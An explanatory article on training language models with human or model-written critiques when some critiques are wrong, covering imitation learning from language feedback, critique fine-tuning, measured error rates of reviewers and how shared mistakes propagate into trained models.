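# Training language models on human critiques when some of the critiques are wrong

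## What is critique-based training, and what makes a critique mistaken?

Critique-based training is a family of methods for improving a language model with written criticism of its own outputs. A critic reads something the model wrote and explains what is wrong with it, and a training procedure uses that explanation to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The critic is often a person, though many recent studies use a second model instead. Researchers tend to use the broader term "feedback". *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of one branch of these methods, lists human critique alongside compiler errors and failed software tests. The distinction matters here because people sometimes report errors that don't exist, which compilers rarely do.

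Given the text so far, a language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights to make the tokens that actually come next more probable. The model therefore learns to continue bad documents as well as good ones. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* that code models learn from programs scraped from the internet, including their bugs and security holes.

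Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply pairs of input and target text, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make each target more probable given its input. The procedure treats every target as correct, so it also makes any errors in the targets more probable.

Human judgement enters training through the choice of targets or through scores. The usual ways of collecting it ask only for a rating or a choice between two outputs. In standard reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and shifts towards those that score well. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as running on "a single bit of information" per attempt. When someone prefers summary A to summary B, the choice doesn't show whether A was more accurate,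 shorter or just better phrased. A sentence of critique can point to the error, name the requirement that the output broke and suggest a repair.

Critiques should also take less time to write than demonstrations, since finding a fault is usually easier than writing a faultless answer, but the difference can be small. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), annotators took about 62 seconds on average to compare two summaries, 183 to criticise one and 196 to write an ideal one. Critiques can also carry more misinformation than comparisons because they carry more information. A mistaken critique can introduce a falsehood into a text that had none, whereas a mistaken comparison can only favour the worse of two existing texts.

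### Imitation learning from language feedback

The best-known procedure is imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues introduced its steps in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), then named it and tested it on a larger scale in a 2023 paper. In both studies, models summarised Reddit posts. In one post from the 2022 study, a woman wonders whether to raise an old suspicion with her boyfriend.

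1. The model reads the post, *c*, and writes a first summary, *x₀*. Here it wrote that the author was wondering whether to ask "her committed boyfriend if he lied about visiting an old flame".
2. A person writes a critique, *f*. This critic wanted several additions, among them that the boyfriend had already denied the visit when she asked him once before, and that he had lied to her in the past.
3. A model reads the post, the first summary and the critique together and writes several refinements, new versions of the summary. It wrote 20 per post in 2022 and five in 2023.
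4. A selection step picks the refinement, *x₁*, that best incorporates the critique. The winner in this case mentions both the denial and the earlier lies.
5. The developers fine-tune a model to produce *x₁* from *c* alone.

The fifth step fine-tunes the model on the refinements. These come from π(*x₁* | *c*, *x₀*, *f*), but fine-tuning maximises log π(*x₁* | *c*), which leaves out the critique and the first draft. Afterwards the model should write the better summary on its first attempt, without a critic. The critique, right or wrong, affects the weights only through the text of *x₁*.

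In 2022 two of the researchers wrote 100 critiques, and evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 51% of the time. In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues hired annotators, collected critiques on 5,000 posts and used a harder comparison, with summaries the annotators had written carefully. The ILF model won 31.3% of those comparisons, and a model fine-tuned directly on human summaries won 28.9%. This lead is small, given a standard error of 1.7 points on each figure.

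Chen and colleagues applied the method to programming. They asked people to critique programs that had failed their unit tests (small automatic checks of whether code gives the right answers), and kept only the refinements that passed. This last step is an outcome check, a test of the revised output that does not rely on the critique. Fine-tuning on 78 refinements raised the share of tasks the model solved in one attempt from 26% to 36%.

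ILF has two main alternatives. One, used by Song and colleagues, is to train the model to predict the critique from the task and the flawed output, in addition to its ordinary training. The other is self-distillation, which *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) defines as using one model in two roles. As the student, it works from the question alone, and as the self-teacher, it has the critique as well. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the self-teacher's.

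### How a critique can be wrong

A critique is mistaken if following it makes the output worse or leaves its real fault in place. The critiques in the table are invented, and they assume that the one serious fault in the earlier summary of the boyfriend post is the missing denial. An omission is a reasonable example because 77% of the critiques that Scheurer and colleagues collected in 2023 concerned missing information, while 16% concerned factual accuracy.

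| The critic's mistake | Example | If the model obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a fault that does not exist | "The other woman was a colleague, not an old flame." | A true statement becomes false |
| Names the wrong fault | "This is hard to follow because it is a question. Make it a statement." | The wording changes and the denial is still missing |
| Proposes a wrong fix | "Say that she has already asked him and that he admitted it." | A falsehood fills the gap |
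| Criticises something irrelevant | "It does not say what the couple had been drinking." | A trivial detail takes up space |
| Misses the real fault | "Good summary, nothing to change." | The summary stays incomplete |

Invented faults and wrong fixes do the most direct harm, because they put false statements into the training target. A wrong fix may be harder to catch, because the critique identifies a real fault and a reviewer who checks only whether the summary now covers the earlier conversation will approve it.

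Such mistakes occur in practice. Chen and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, criticise programs that had all failed their tests, and read 50 of its critiques. In 14% the model found nothing to correct, and 8% were unrelated to the program's problem. The human critiques in the comparison had neither defect, but the researchers had already checked them by hand and discarded the incorrect ones.

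*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for models that review scientific papers, instead classifies invalid criticisms by cause. A criticism is invalid if it rests on a hallucination or a misunderstanding, or if it asks for something unreasonable. *Double-Checker* (2025), a method for training models to criticise their own reasoning, divides each critique into an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict on whether the answer is correct. Any of these parts can be wrong while the others are right, as when a critic correctly judges an answer wrong but gives bad advice about it.

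In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) have experts critique captions for video clips. They ask that a critique be accurate, complete and constructive, and they deliberately spoiled good critiques in each of these respects. One good critique corrects the colour of a man's clothes from white to black, and changing "black" to "blue" produces a wrong fix. Deleting a necessary correction produces a missed fault. The third change, shortening the clothing critique to "the man is not wearing white", is a borderline case. The shortened critique identifies a real fault without giving the correction, but a model that can see the video may be able to supply the right colour. By the definition above, this critique is weak rather than mistaken.

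The quality of the refinement does not show whether the critique was sound, because a model can write a correct answer after a useless critique if it would have found the answer anyway. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which trains a strong model with critiques from a weaker one, therefore judges the critique separately from the answer that follows it. The definition of a mistaken critique includes "if followed" for the same reason, so that it covers what the advice would do whether or not the model takes it.

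### Mistakes and differences of taste

Some criticism is a matter of judgment. The annotators' instructions in the 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues list six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and warn that none of these are "simple yes/no matters". One critic may find a summary too terse and another find it about right without either being mistaken, and annotators who compare the same pair of summaries often disagree. But a critic can be wrong about whether the boyfriend denied the visit, because the post gives the answer. Real critiques contain both kinds of criticism. The critic in the 2022 example also wanted the word "committed" removed, saying the post did not emphasise it, and a reasonable reader could argue either side.

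A written standard can make a critique right or wrong where it would otherwise be a matter of taste. People often use "bird's-eye view" for any shot from high up, but the specification that Cen and colleagues developed with more than 100 video professionals limits the term to shots from a camera pointing straight down. A critic who applies it to a slanted shot is wrong under that specification, but would otherwise just be following common usage.

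Whether a critique is mistaken also depends on who is entitled to set the task. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model's answer includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." On the usual reading of the request, the first answer was right. If the feedback comes from the user, it is new information about what the user wants, and the model should comply. If it comes from a hired annotator who misread the request, it is a mistaken critique. Given the feedback, the model assigned a lower probability to the part of its answer that included *n*, but it could not distinguish the two cases because the wording is the same in both.

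### The error fraction

The error fraction, written ε, is the share of critiques in the training data that are mistaken:

ε = number of mistaken critiques ÷ number of all critiques

If 500 critiques in a set of 5,000 are mistaken, the fraction of mistaken critiques, ε, is 0.1. Differences of taste do not count as mistakes. A critique that makes several points counts once and is judged by how the output would change if a model followed all of it, so a critique with three good corrections and one trivial slip would normally count as valid.

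Two datasets with the same ε can do very different amounts of damage. The mistaken critiques in one might all be lazy approvals of flawed summaries, while those in the other are confident false corrections. ε also does not equal the share of training targets that are wrong, because the refining model may ignore a mistaken critique, and an outcome check may discard the result if the model follows it. With good enough unit tests, the programming version of ILF could start from a high ε and still train almost entirely on correct programs.

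Outside deliberate experiments, ε is hard to measure because doing so requires a judge more reliable than the critics, and often none exists. This problem is worst in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot fully evaluate themselves.

### Two rival expectations

One view is that as models become more capable, they will ignore bad critiques, because they know enough about the task to act only on the advice that makes sense. Chen and colleagues report that InstructGPT's refinements were often correct even when its critique was not. This is limited evidence for that view, since the same model wrote both the critique and the refinement and had no outside authority to overrule. In the 2023 summarisation study, a model that was told only to improve the summary, without seeing the critique, still fixed the critic's main complaint 31% of the time,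 against 50% when it could read the critique, so part of a refinement comes from the model's own judgement.

The other view is that more capable models carry out bad critiques better, because the ability to follow written advice grows with scale. Scheurer and colleagues tested this ability in 2022 by asking models to delete particular offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The smallest version of GPT-3 succeeded 1% of the time, a version with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) 9%, and the largest, with 175 billion, 38.5%. More recently, Hübotter and colleagues found that the gains from self-distillation grow with model size, and they suggest that larger models make better use of the text they are given. A model that gets better at following correct critiques will presumably also get better at following mistaken ones, such as "say that he admitted it" when he denied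 it, unless it also gets better at recognizing which critiques are mistaken.

None of these experiments trained a model on critiques that the researchers knew to be wrong. The evidence for the first view comes from models that were merely given a poor critique or none, and the evidence for the second comes from valid instructions and feedback. The two views are also partly compatible. A model given the Reddit post can check whether the boyfriend denied anything, but it cannot check a critic's claim about facts that appear in neither its input nor its training data. On such claims, a more capable model may only follow the critique more closely.

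## How does a mistaken critique get into a trained model?

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) fine-tunes a model on refinements alone, so a false claim in a critique reaches the trained model only if the refining model writes it into the new text and the selection step picks that text as the training target. Neither step is good at stopping false claims, partly because the mathematics behind the method assumes that the critiques are sound.

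### The assumption in the derivation

Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF from an ideal that nobody can reach directly. For a Reddit post *c*, they imagine a distribution over all possible summaries, p_ideal(*x₁*), in which better summaries are more probable. A model fine-tuned on samples from it would learn to write good summaries. Since nobody can draw those samples, the researchers use importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. It draws from an easier distribution, q, and gives each draw the weight p_ideal/q to correct for the difference. Their q is the ILF procedure itself:

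q(*x₁*) = Σ π(*x₁* | *x₀*, *f*) · p(*f* | *x₀*) · π(*x₀* | *c*)

The sum runs over all possible first drafts *x₀* and critiques *f*. From right to left, its factors describe a model drafting a summary, a critic commenting on it, and a refining model rewriting it. Mistaken critiques enter through the middle factor, p(*f* | *x₀*), which is the distribution of critiques that critics actually write. If a share ε of critiques is mistaken, q is a mixture in which a share ε of refinements comes from mistaken critiques and the remaining 1 − ε from valid ones.

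With the right weights, this mixture would do little harm. Suppose a critic of the post about the boyfriend who denied visiting an old flame wrongly says he admitted it. The refining model might then write "admitted" 60% of the time and "denied" 40% of the time, while the ideal distribution has 5% and 95%. The weights would be 0.05/0.6 for the false version and 0.95/0.4 for the true one, so each true summary would count more than 28 times as much as each false one.

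Nobody can calculate q, because that would require summing over every possible draft and critique. Scheurer and colleagues instead treat q as constant, which they say implies that the samples are "all equally good due to the high quality of human feedback". In their appendix, they give an alternative derivation of ILF as Bayesian inference. There they also assume that feedback is informative and high-quality, and conclude from this that the refinement will be better than the draft.

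When the assumption is false, the method no longer gives less weight to texts that critics ask for too often. A reward function, R, still scores each refinement and could in principle catch the false ones. But in a second substitution, the method scores the summary with the draft and the critique in view, R(*x₁* | *x₀*, *f*, *c*), rather than against the post alone, R(*x₁* | *c*), because quality is easier to assess that way. This is sensible if the critique is right, but a wrong critique becomes part of the evidence for judging the summary.

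Finally, they keep only the highest-scoring refinement for each post. The scores compare refinements of the same post, so every post supplies exactly one training target, however bad its critique was. If all five refinements state that the boyfriend admitted the visit, one of them still goes into the training set.

### Selection by obedience

To compute R, Scheurer and colleagues show an instruction-following model the post, the draft, the critique and a refinement, and ask whether the refinement incorporates the feedback. R is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", averaged over five wordings of the question. A colleague who had not worked on the project wrote the wordings, with instructions to find prompts that would select high-quality summaries. Two of them describe what makes a good summary, but all five end by asking whether the summary incorporates the feedback. A model that takes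 the question literally should therefore answer "yes" for a summary that repeats a critic's false claim.

The 2022 version of the method followed the critique even more literally. It converted the critique and each refinement into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picked the refinement whose numbers were closest to the critique's. Given the critique "say that he admitted it", this rule would tend to favour a summary that says he admitted it.

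An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Let ε be 0.2, and let *b*, the chance that a refinement obeys a mistaken critique, be 0.6. Assume that obeying a mistaken critique always spoils the target. With one refinement per critique, the spoiled share of all targets is ε × *b*, or 12%. With five refinements, a selector that always recognises obedience will find an obedient one unless all five ignored the critique. If the refinements are independent, the spoiled share is

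ε × (1 − (1 − *b*)⁵) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 19.8%

Almost every mistaken critique now produces a spoiled target. Selection also removes the benefit of a refining model that follows mistaken critiques less often than valid ones. Suppose the model follows valid critiques more often, at a rate *g* of 0.9. With one refinement per critique, 72% of targets follow valid critiques and 12% follow mistaken ones, so about one in seven of the critiques followed is mistaken. With five refinements and a perfect obedience selector, the figure is about one in five, the same as if the model followed valid and mistaken critiques equally often.

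Real selection is far less effective than this. Refinements of one critique are not independent, because the same model writes them all from the same text. In the 2023 study, single refinements dealt with the critic's main complaint 49.6% of the time. Selecting among five raised this to only 57.4%, whereas a perfect selector with five independent refinements would have raised it to about 97%. A similar gain of eight points would raise *b* in the example from 0.6 to about 0.68, and the spoiled share from 12% to about 13.6%. These figures are a guess, because the critiques in the study were presumably mostly valid and a model may treat mistaken ones differently.

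The selector was also a weak judge of quality. Human evaluators preferred its choice to a random refinement 56.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points, where chance would give 50%. Choosing the longest refinement won 65.0% of the time. A weak selector offers some accidental protection because it does little to concentrate errors. A developer who used a better model but asked it the same question would probably get more refinements that faithfully follow valid critiques, but also more training targets spoiled by mistaken ones.

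Fine-tuning on a spoiled target makes the false summary more probable for that post. Whether it also makes the model less faithful to other posts depends on how many targets share the fault and how similar those targets are. Scheurer and colleagues did not test this or track mistaken critiques through the procedure, so the percentages of spoiled targets here are calculated rather than measured experimentally.

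ILF can also run in rounds, with the fine-tuned model writing the drafts for the next set of critics. An error learned in the first round may appear in the second round's drafts. A careful critic could remove it, but one who shares the misconception would approve it.

### Selection by outcome

Programming allows a stricter selection rule. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) presents summarisation and programming as two uses of the same algorithm, but the programming version scores refinements with unit tests. In their 2023 paper on code, Chen and colleagues include the tests in q itself, adding two factors to the three terms in the formula above. One factor is zero unless the first program fails its tests, and the other is zero unless the refinement passes them. A refinement that follows a bad critique and fails the tests therefore cannot become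 a target.

This version can also drop a task, which the summarisation version cannot do. Chen and colleagues first trained a refining model on 44 tasks for which people had written both critiques and repairs, then used it to write 30 refinements for each of 128 other tasks. Only 19% of the refinements passed, but 61% of the tasks had at least one that did. The researchers took one passing program from each of those 78 tasks as training data and dropped the other 50.

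Generating extra refinements therefore helps when tests select among them. In the invented example, where a refinement follows a mistaken critique 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent refinements does not follow it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A selector that favors following the critique would pass over that refinement, but tests will accept it if the program works.

The main harm from a bad critique is then a lost training example. Chen and colleagues measured something close to this before training their refining model, by shuffling the critiques so that each program came with a critique of a different program. The untrained model produced a working repair within ten attempts on 13.8% of tasks with the right critiques and 4.0% with the shuffled ones. This experiment only showed irrelevant critiques to a model. The researchers did not test how well the method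 copes with mistaken human critiques, because they had already discarded the ones they found.

Tests do not remove every error, as one of the paper's examples helps show. The task is to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The flawed program sorts the list and adds the first three numbers, even if some are negative or zero. The critiques in this table are invented.

| Critique | If the model obeys | Do the tests reject the result? |
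|---|---|---|
| "Nothing needs to change." | The program stays the same | Yes, since the first version failed |
| "Give the list a clearer name." | Only the name changes | Yes, for the same reason |
| "Add the three highest numbers instead." | Most answers are wrong | Yes, with any ordinary test |
| "Ignore negative numbers." | The program still counts zero as positive | Only if a test has a zero among the lowest numbers |
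| "Ignore zero and negatives, and replace the built-in sort with your own." | The answers are right, but the code is longer and probably slower | No |

The fourth critique is the most worrying because it proposes a plausible repair that is almost right. Each task in this dataset comes with only three tests, and the one printed in the task description uses the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7, which the original faulty program already handles correctly. A critic who forgets about zero could easily produce a target program that passes all three tests and teaches the model the same oversight. The last critique gets the main repair right but also gives bad advice about something the tests do not measure. Tests can miss security holes and misleading comments in the same way.

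Programs that pass the tests are not all equally useful for training. When InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the refinements, the fine-tuned model solved 19% or 25% of tasks in one attempt, depending on how many examples the prompt contained, which was no better than before fine-tuning. InstructGPT's critiques were often poor, but that may not be the cause, because fine-tuning on the dataset's own correct reference solutions gave only 22%. Chen and colleagues suspect that those solutions differ too much from the programs the model would naturally write, and InstructGPT's refinements may have had the same problem.

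In ILF, a mistaken critique does no harm if the refining model does not follow it, because ILF keeps only the program. Methods that also train on the critique need a separate check on it, like the one in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*.

### When the critique is the target

Some methods train the model to write the critique itself. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, give a model a question *x* and an answer *y* that may be wrong, and train it to produce a critique *c*. (In the ILF formulas, *c* stood for the Reddit post.) The objective is to maximise

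log P(*c* | *x*, *y*)

Training a model to write critiques is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a critique in place of an answer. Each token of the critique is a training target, so the model is trained to reproduce any false sentence word for word. There is no refinement step in which another model could ignore the error, and no revised answer to test. After training, however, users ask the model to solve problems directly and never see a critique. A false critique can therefore affect those solutions only indirectly, through what the model learned from it about the subject or about judging answers.

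Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection of material from educational and quiz websites, mostly on mathematics and science. They estimated that more than half of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, wrote a critique of each answer that ended in a verdict of right or wrong.

Training on critiques raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 37.8% to 57.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on GPT-4o's own answers to the questions gave 50.4%, so copying a better model does not explain the whole gain.

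Whether flawed text was the input or the target made a large difference for the more general Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 37.4% before training. Fine-tuning it on the unfiltered web answers cut the score to 20.2%, while training it to write GPT-4o's critiques of those answers raised it to 48.6%. Fine-tuning on web answers that GPT-4o had judged correct gave 38.2%, which suggests that wrong answers caused much of the drop, although the filter may also have changed the mix of questions. The errors here are in the solutions, not the critiques. A model can evidently learn from a bad answer if it is trained to write a mostly sound critique of it.

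Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of the critiques and report that roughly 20% contained inaccuracies, such as objections to correct steps, missed errors and imprecise explanations. At that rate, about 10,000 of the 50,000 targets would contain inaccuracies. The sample was small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. The inaccuracy rate is also not quite the same as the error fraction ε, since an imprecise explanation may still lead to a better answer.

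The description of the dataset contains another hint of error. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, while the researchers say that over 50% were wrong. If both figures are right, GPT-4o must have approved more than 6% of all the answers despite their being wrong.

One of the two faulty critiques that the paper prints is GPT-4o's critique of an answer about why two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always at right angles as seen from the centre. The answer correctly explains why a supposed counterexample fails. The critique makes essentially the same argument and calls the answer "on the right track", but its verdict is "wrong". A model trained on this text learns to give a false verdict after a sound explanation.

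In the second case, GPT-4o approved a wrong solution to a quadratic equation:

43*x*²/5 + 5*x* + 28/5 = 0

Multiplying the equation by 5 gives 43*x*² + 25*x* + 28 = 0, so the roots are (−25 ± *i*√4191)/86. The solution had −5 where it should have had −25. GPT-4o's critique defended this result with invented arithmetic, including an unexplained factor of √19.67 that makes two numbers match. Wang and colleagues rightly call the critique inadequate, but their printed correction is also wrong. It keeps the solution's earlier error of giving 4*ac* as 238 instead of 192.64, and arrives at (−25 ± 5*i*√213)/86. Estimates of critique error depend on judgements like this one, and the people making them can miss mistakes even when looking for them.

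Error rates also vary with the critic's task. *Med-CoDE* (2025), a method for evaluating medical answers, uses critiques from an OpenAI model to train a smaller critic. In a manual review of 265 of these critiques, about 240 were accurate, an error rate of around 9%. The OpenAI model's task was easier because it could compare each answer with a reference answer instead of determining the correct answer itself.

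It is hard to say how much the inaccurate critiques hurt the performance of Wang and colleagues' model. When they replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as critic, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 57.1% to 52.0%, still well above the 40.4% from fine-tuning on verified web answers. Critique fine-tuning can therefore work with imperfect critics. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of mistaken critiques, because GPT-4o-mini probably made more mistakes and may also have written less helpful critiques when it was right. The researchers do not report its error rate.

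Later studies found that critique fine-tuning can harm a model for reasons unrelated to mistaken critiques, so a drop in performance does not by itself show that such critiques are the cause. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, fine-tuned an instruction-trained Llama model on Wang and colleagues' data. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to the training objective, which pulls the model towards writing critiques when it should be answering. Wang and colleagues had seen a small improvement on the same test, but they started from a model without instruction training, which had less of this ability to lose. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that the same data also lowers the performance of a model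 that reasons at length before it answers, and links this to the short reasoning in the data.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues propose a method that puts the critique in the input during training and uses a refined answer as the target. To test whether a bad critique matters when the target stays the same, they kept the questions, first answers and targets fixed and changed only the critiques. With critiques taken from unrelated problems, the trained model solved 18.3% of the problems in AMC23, a set of competition questions, compared with 26.7% when they replaced every critique with the same generic comment. The set is small, and these critiques were irrelevant rather than false. Still, the result suggests that bad guidance can affect what a model learns even when it doesn't change the text the model is learning to write.

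## How often are human critiques wrong, and are the mistakes random?

Published error rates for written criticism range from under 3% to over 25%, largely because researchers count different things as errors. These figures come from peer review, where other experts can check a critic's claims against the paper, not from the critiques used in ILF.

Scheurer and colleagues checked their summarisation annotators' comparisons between pairs of summaries, but not their critiques. On a selection of posts, annotators agreed with each other about which summary was better 70.0% of the time and with the researchers 81.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

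We can roughly estimate the error rate by assuming that every comparison has a right answer and that annotators err independently with probability *e*. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², which equals 0.70 when *e* is about 0.18. Annotators' agreement with the researchers gives an error rate of 0.19, if the researchers were always right. The true rate could be lower, because some of the disagreement was surely a matter of taste, or higher, because annotators who share a misconception agree with each other. These estimates are also for comparisons, and someone who picks the worse of two summaries may still write a sound critique of a third.

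### Errors in what critics write

In *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students checked 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A criticism counted as misinformed if it was incorrect or rested on a false premise, and a question if the paper already answered it.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer for each paper. Criticisms from the best reviewers were correct 92.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the worst, and three AI reviewers scored in between. Part of the gap between the best and worst reviewers comes from the study's design, because the same scientists judged the criticisms and ranked the reviewers.

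The scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two of them independently judged 908 criticisms and gave the same verdict on 85.8%, but most criticisms were correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28. Together, the two statistics imply that the scientists agreed that about 4% of the criticisms were wrong and disagreed about another 14%. Two experts could therefore report similar error rates while objecting to mostly different criticisms.

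In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) relabelled comments from several such audits, including the one by Kim and colleagues, and counted only factual errors about the paper under review. In one example, a reviewer complained that the researchers had tested their method only on Gopher, a model that outsiders could not use, although an appendix reported the same test on a public model.

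| Audit | Criticisms checked | What counts as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues | Weaknesses listed by human reviewers, machine learning | Incorrect, or rests on a false premise | 15.2% |
| Ryu and colleagues | Questions from the same reviewers | The paper already answers it | 26.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Best human reviewer of each science paper | The issue does not exist, or the point is unclear | 7.7% |
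| Kim and colleagues | Worst human reviewer of each science paper | The same | 20.9% |
| Song, Yan and colleagues | Human and AI comments, language processing | Factual error about the paper | 4.8% |
| Song, Yan and colleagues | Human and AI comments, natural sciences | Factual error about the paper | 2.5% |

None of these definitions quite matches the error fraction ε, which depends on how following a critique affects the work. The 2.5% is probably too low because it leaves out errors of judgement, such as a demand for a pointless experiment, which can make a paper worse even if the critique misstates nothing. The 26.4% is probably too high because it includes redundant questions, and an author who answers one usually just repeats something. For expert critics with time to read the work, an ε of 5% to 20% seems plausible, but that range doesn't include faults that critics fail to mention.

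### Errors of omission

Researchers who know where the faults are can measure how many reviewers miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, then asked other contractors to review the code. The reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

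Human reviewers caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that McAleese and colleagues had trained to criticise code. The gap is more striking because the contractors who planted the bugs were supposed to check that a model critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The researchers attribute the human misses mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

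However, on programs with naturally occurring bugs, the models' critiques contained many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than human critiques did. Critiques by contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments fell in between. In ILF, the bugs that humans miss would mostly stay in the training targets, while the imaginary bugs in the models' critiques would add new faults.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers from real training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it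 isn't the error rate of all "flawless" ratings, and persuasive but wrong critiques could have lowered some ratings. But most of these answers were not code, so people evidently overlook faults in ordinary writing too.

Many comments from real code reviews are poor training material even when they are right. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, examined 383 examples from a popular dataset for training models to write such comments and judged 184 (48%) unsuitable. Of these, 98 requested no change, often because the reviewer was only asking a question. Another 61 depended on information outside the code shown, and 25 were too vague to act on. An earlier inspection of automatically collected code-review data, *Code Review Automation* (2024), rejected about 25% of examples as noise. Neither figure is an estimate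 of ε. Comments that depend on missing information are still a concern when training a model to write critiques, because the model can reproduce them only by guessing.

### Why the pattern matters more than the count

Suppose three critics each decide whether a summary contains a factual error, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same summary:

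3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If three critics are each wrong about 20% of summaries and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If all their mistakes come from one shared misconception, they err on the same summaries and the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Adding more critics with the same misconception doesn't lower that rate.

Real critics probably share some mistakes and make others independently. If three critics are all wrong on the same 10% of summaries, and each errs independently on one in nine of the rest, each critic is wrong on 20% of summaries overall. Their majority vote is wrong on about 13.1% of them. Adding more critics brings this figure closer to 10% but never below it, because voting can only remove the independent mistakes.

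In ILF, each output gets only one critique, so critics can't outvote a mistake, but fine-tuning can still partly average out random ones. Each target changes the weights slightly. If critics make mistakes at random, one false correction might change a date and another somebody's job, and nothing in the posts predicts which. The weight changes from these mistakes partly cancel, while those from valid targets add up. Mistakes from a shared misconception don't cancel in this way, because they are predictable from the input. If every critic thinks that "bird's-eye view" covers slanted shots, every caption for a slanted shot gets the same wrong correction, and the model can learn this rule as easily as a true one.

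If ε is 0.1 and the mistakes fall at random, about 90% of the targets are right for every kind of input, and the right answer remains the most probable. If the mistakes instead all fall on one kind of input that makes up a tenth of the data, every target for that kind is wrong, and a model that fits the data perfectly will get all such inputs wrong.

### Do human critics share their mistakes?

Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in about 3% of pairs from human reviewers, compared with 21% of pairs from AI reviewers. These rates cover both right and wrong criticisms, but they suggest that two people seldom make the same mistake about the same text. The same people could still apply one mistaken rule to many texts. A developer who replaces a varied group of human critics with a few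 models may therefore get more uniform mistakes, even if the number stays the same.

Some influences push human judges in the same direction. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive a model's outputs sounded and found that this skewed how annotators marked errors. If confident wording makes faults harder to notice, critics will tend to miss the same faults, and training on their critiques could teach a model to state its errors confidently.

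Incentives can have a similar effect. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset of human feedback, one group of annotators wrote critiques and another edited the model's responses. Editors sometimes rejected the critiques, but when the researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements, the critics were right much more often. The researchers suggest that editors avoided acknowledging faults that would take a lot of work to fix. Anyone paid by the task would have the same bias, which always favors leaving a response unchanged. An editor's rejection is therefore only weak evidence that a critique is wrong.

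These influences are real, but the studies do not show what share of all mistakes they cause. The gaps in knowledge that McAleese and colleagues describe could cause random or systematic mistakes, depending on how similar the contractors' backgrounds are. Contractors who all learned Python from the same tutorials, for example, would miss the same bugs.

### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

Experiments with wrong labels are a close substitute for experiments with mistaken critiques. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three small, older models after replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the training answers with wrong ones. In one task, the models classified reviews as positive or negative, and the wrong answers were flipped labels. The table gives accuracy on a clean test set.

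| Model | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

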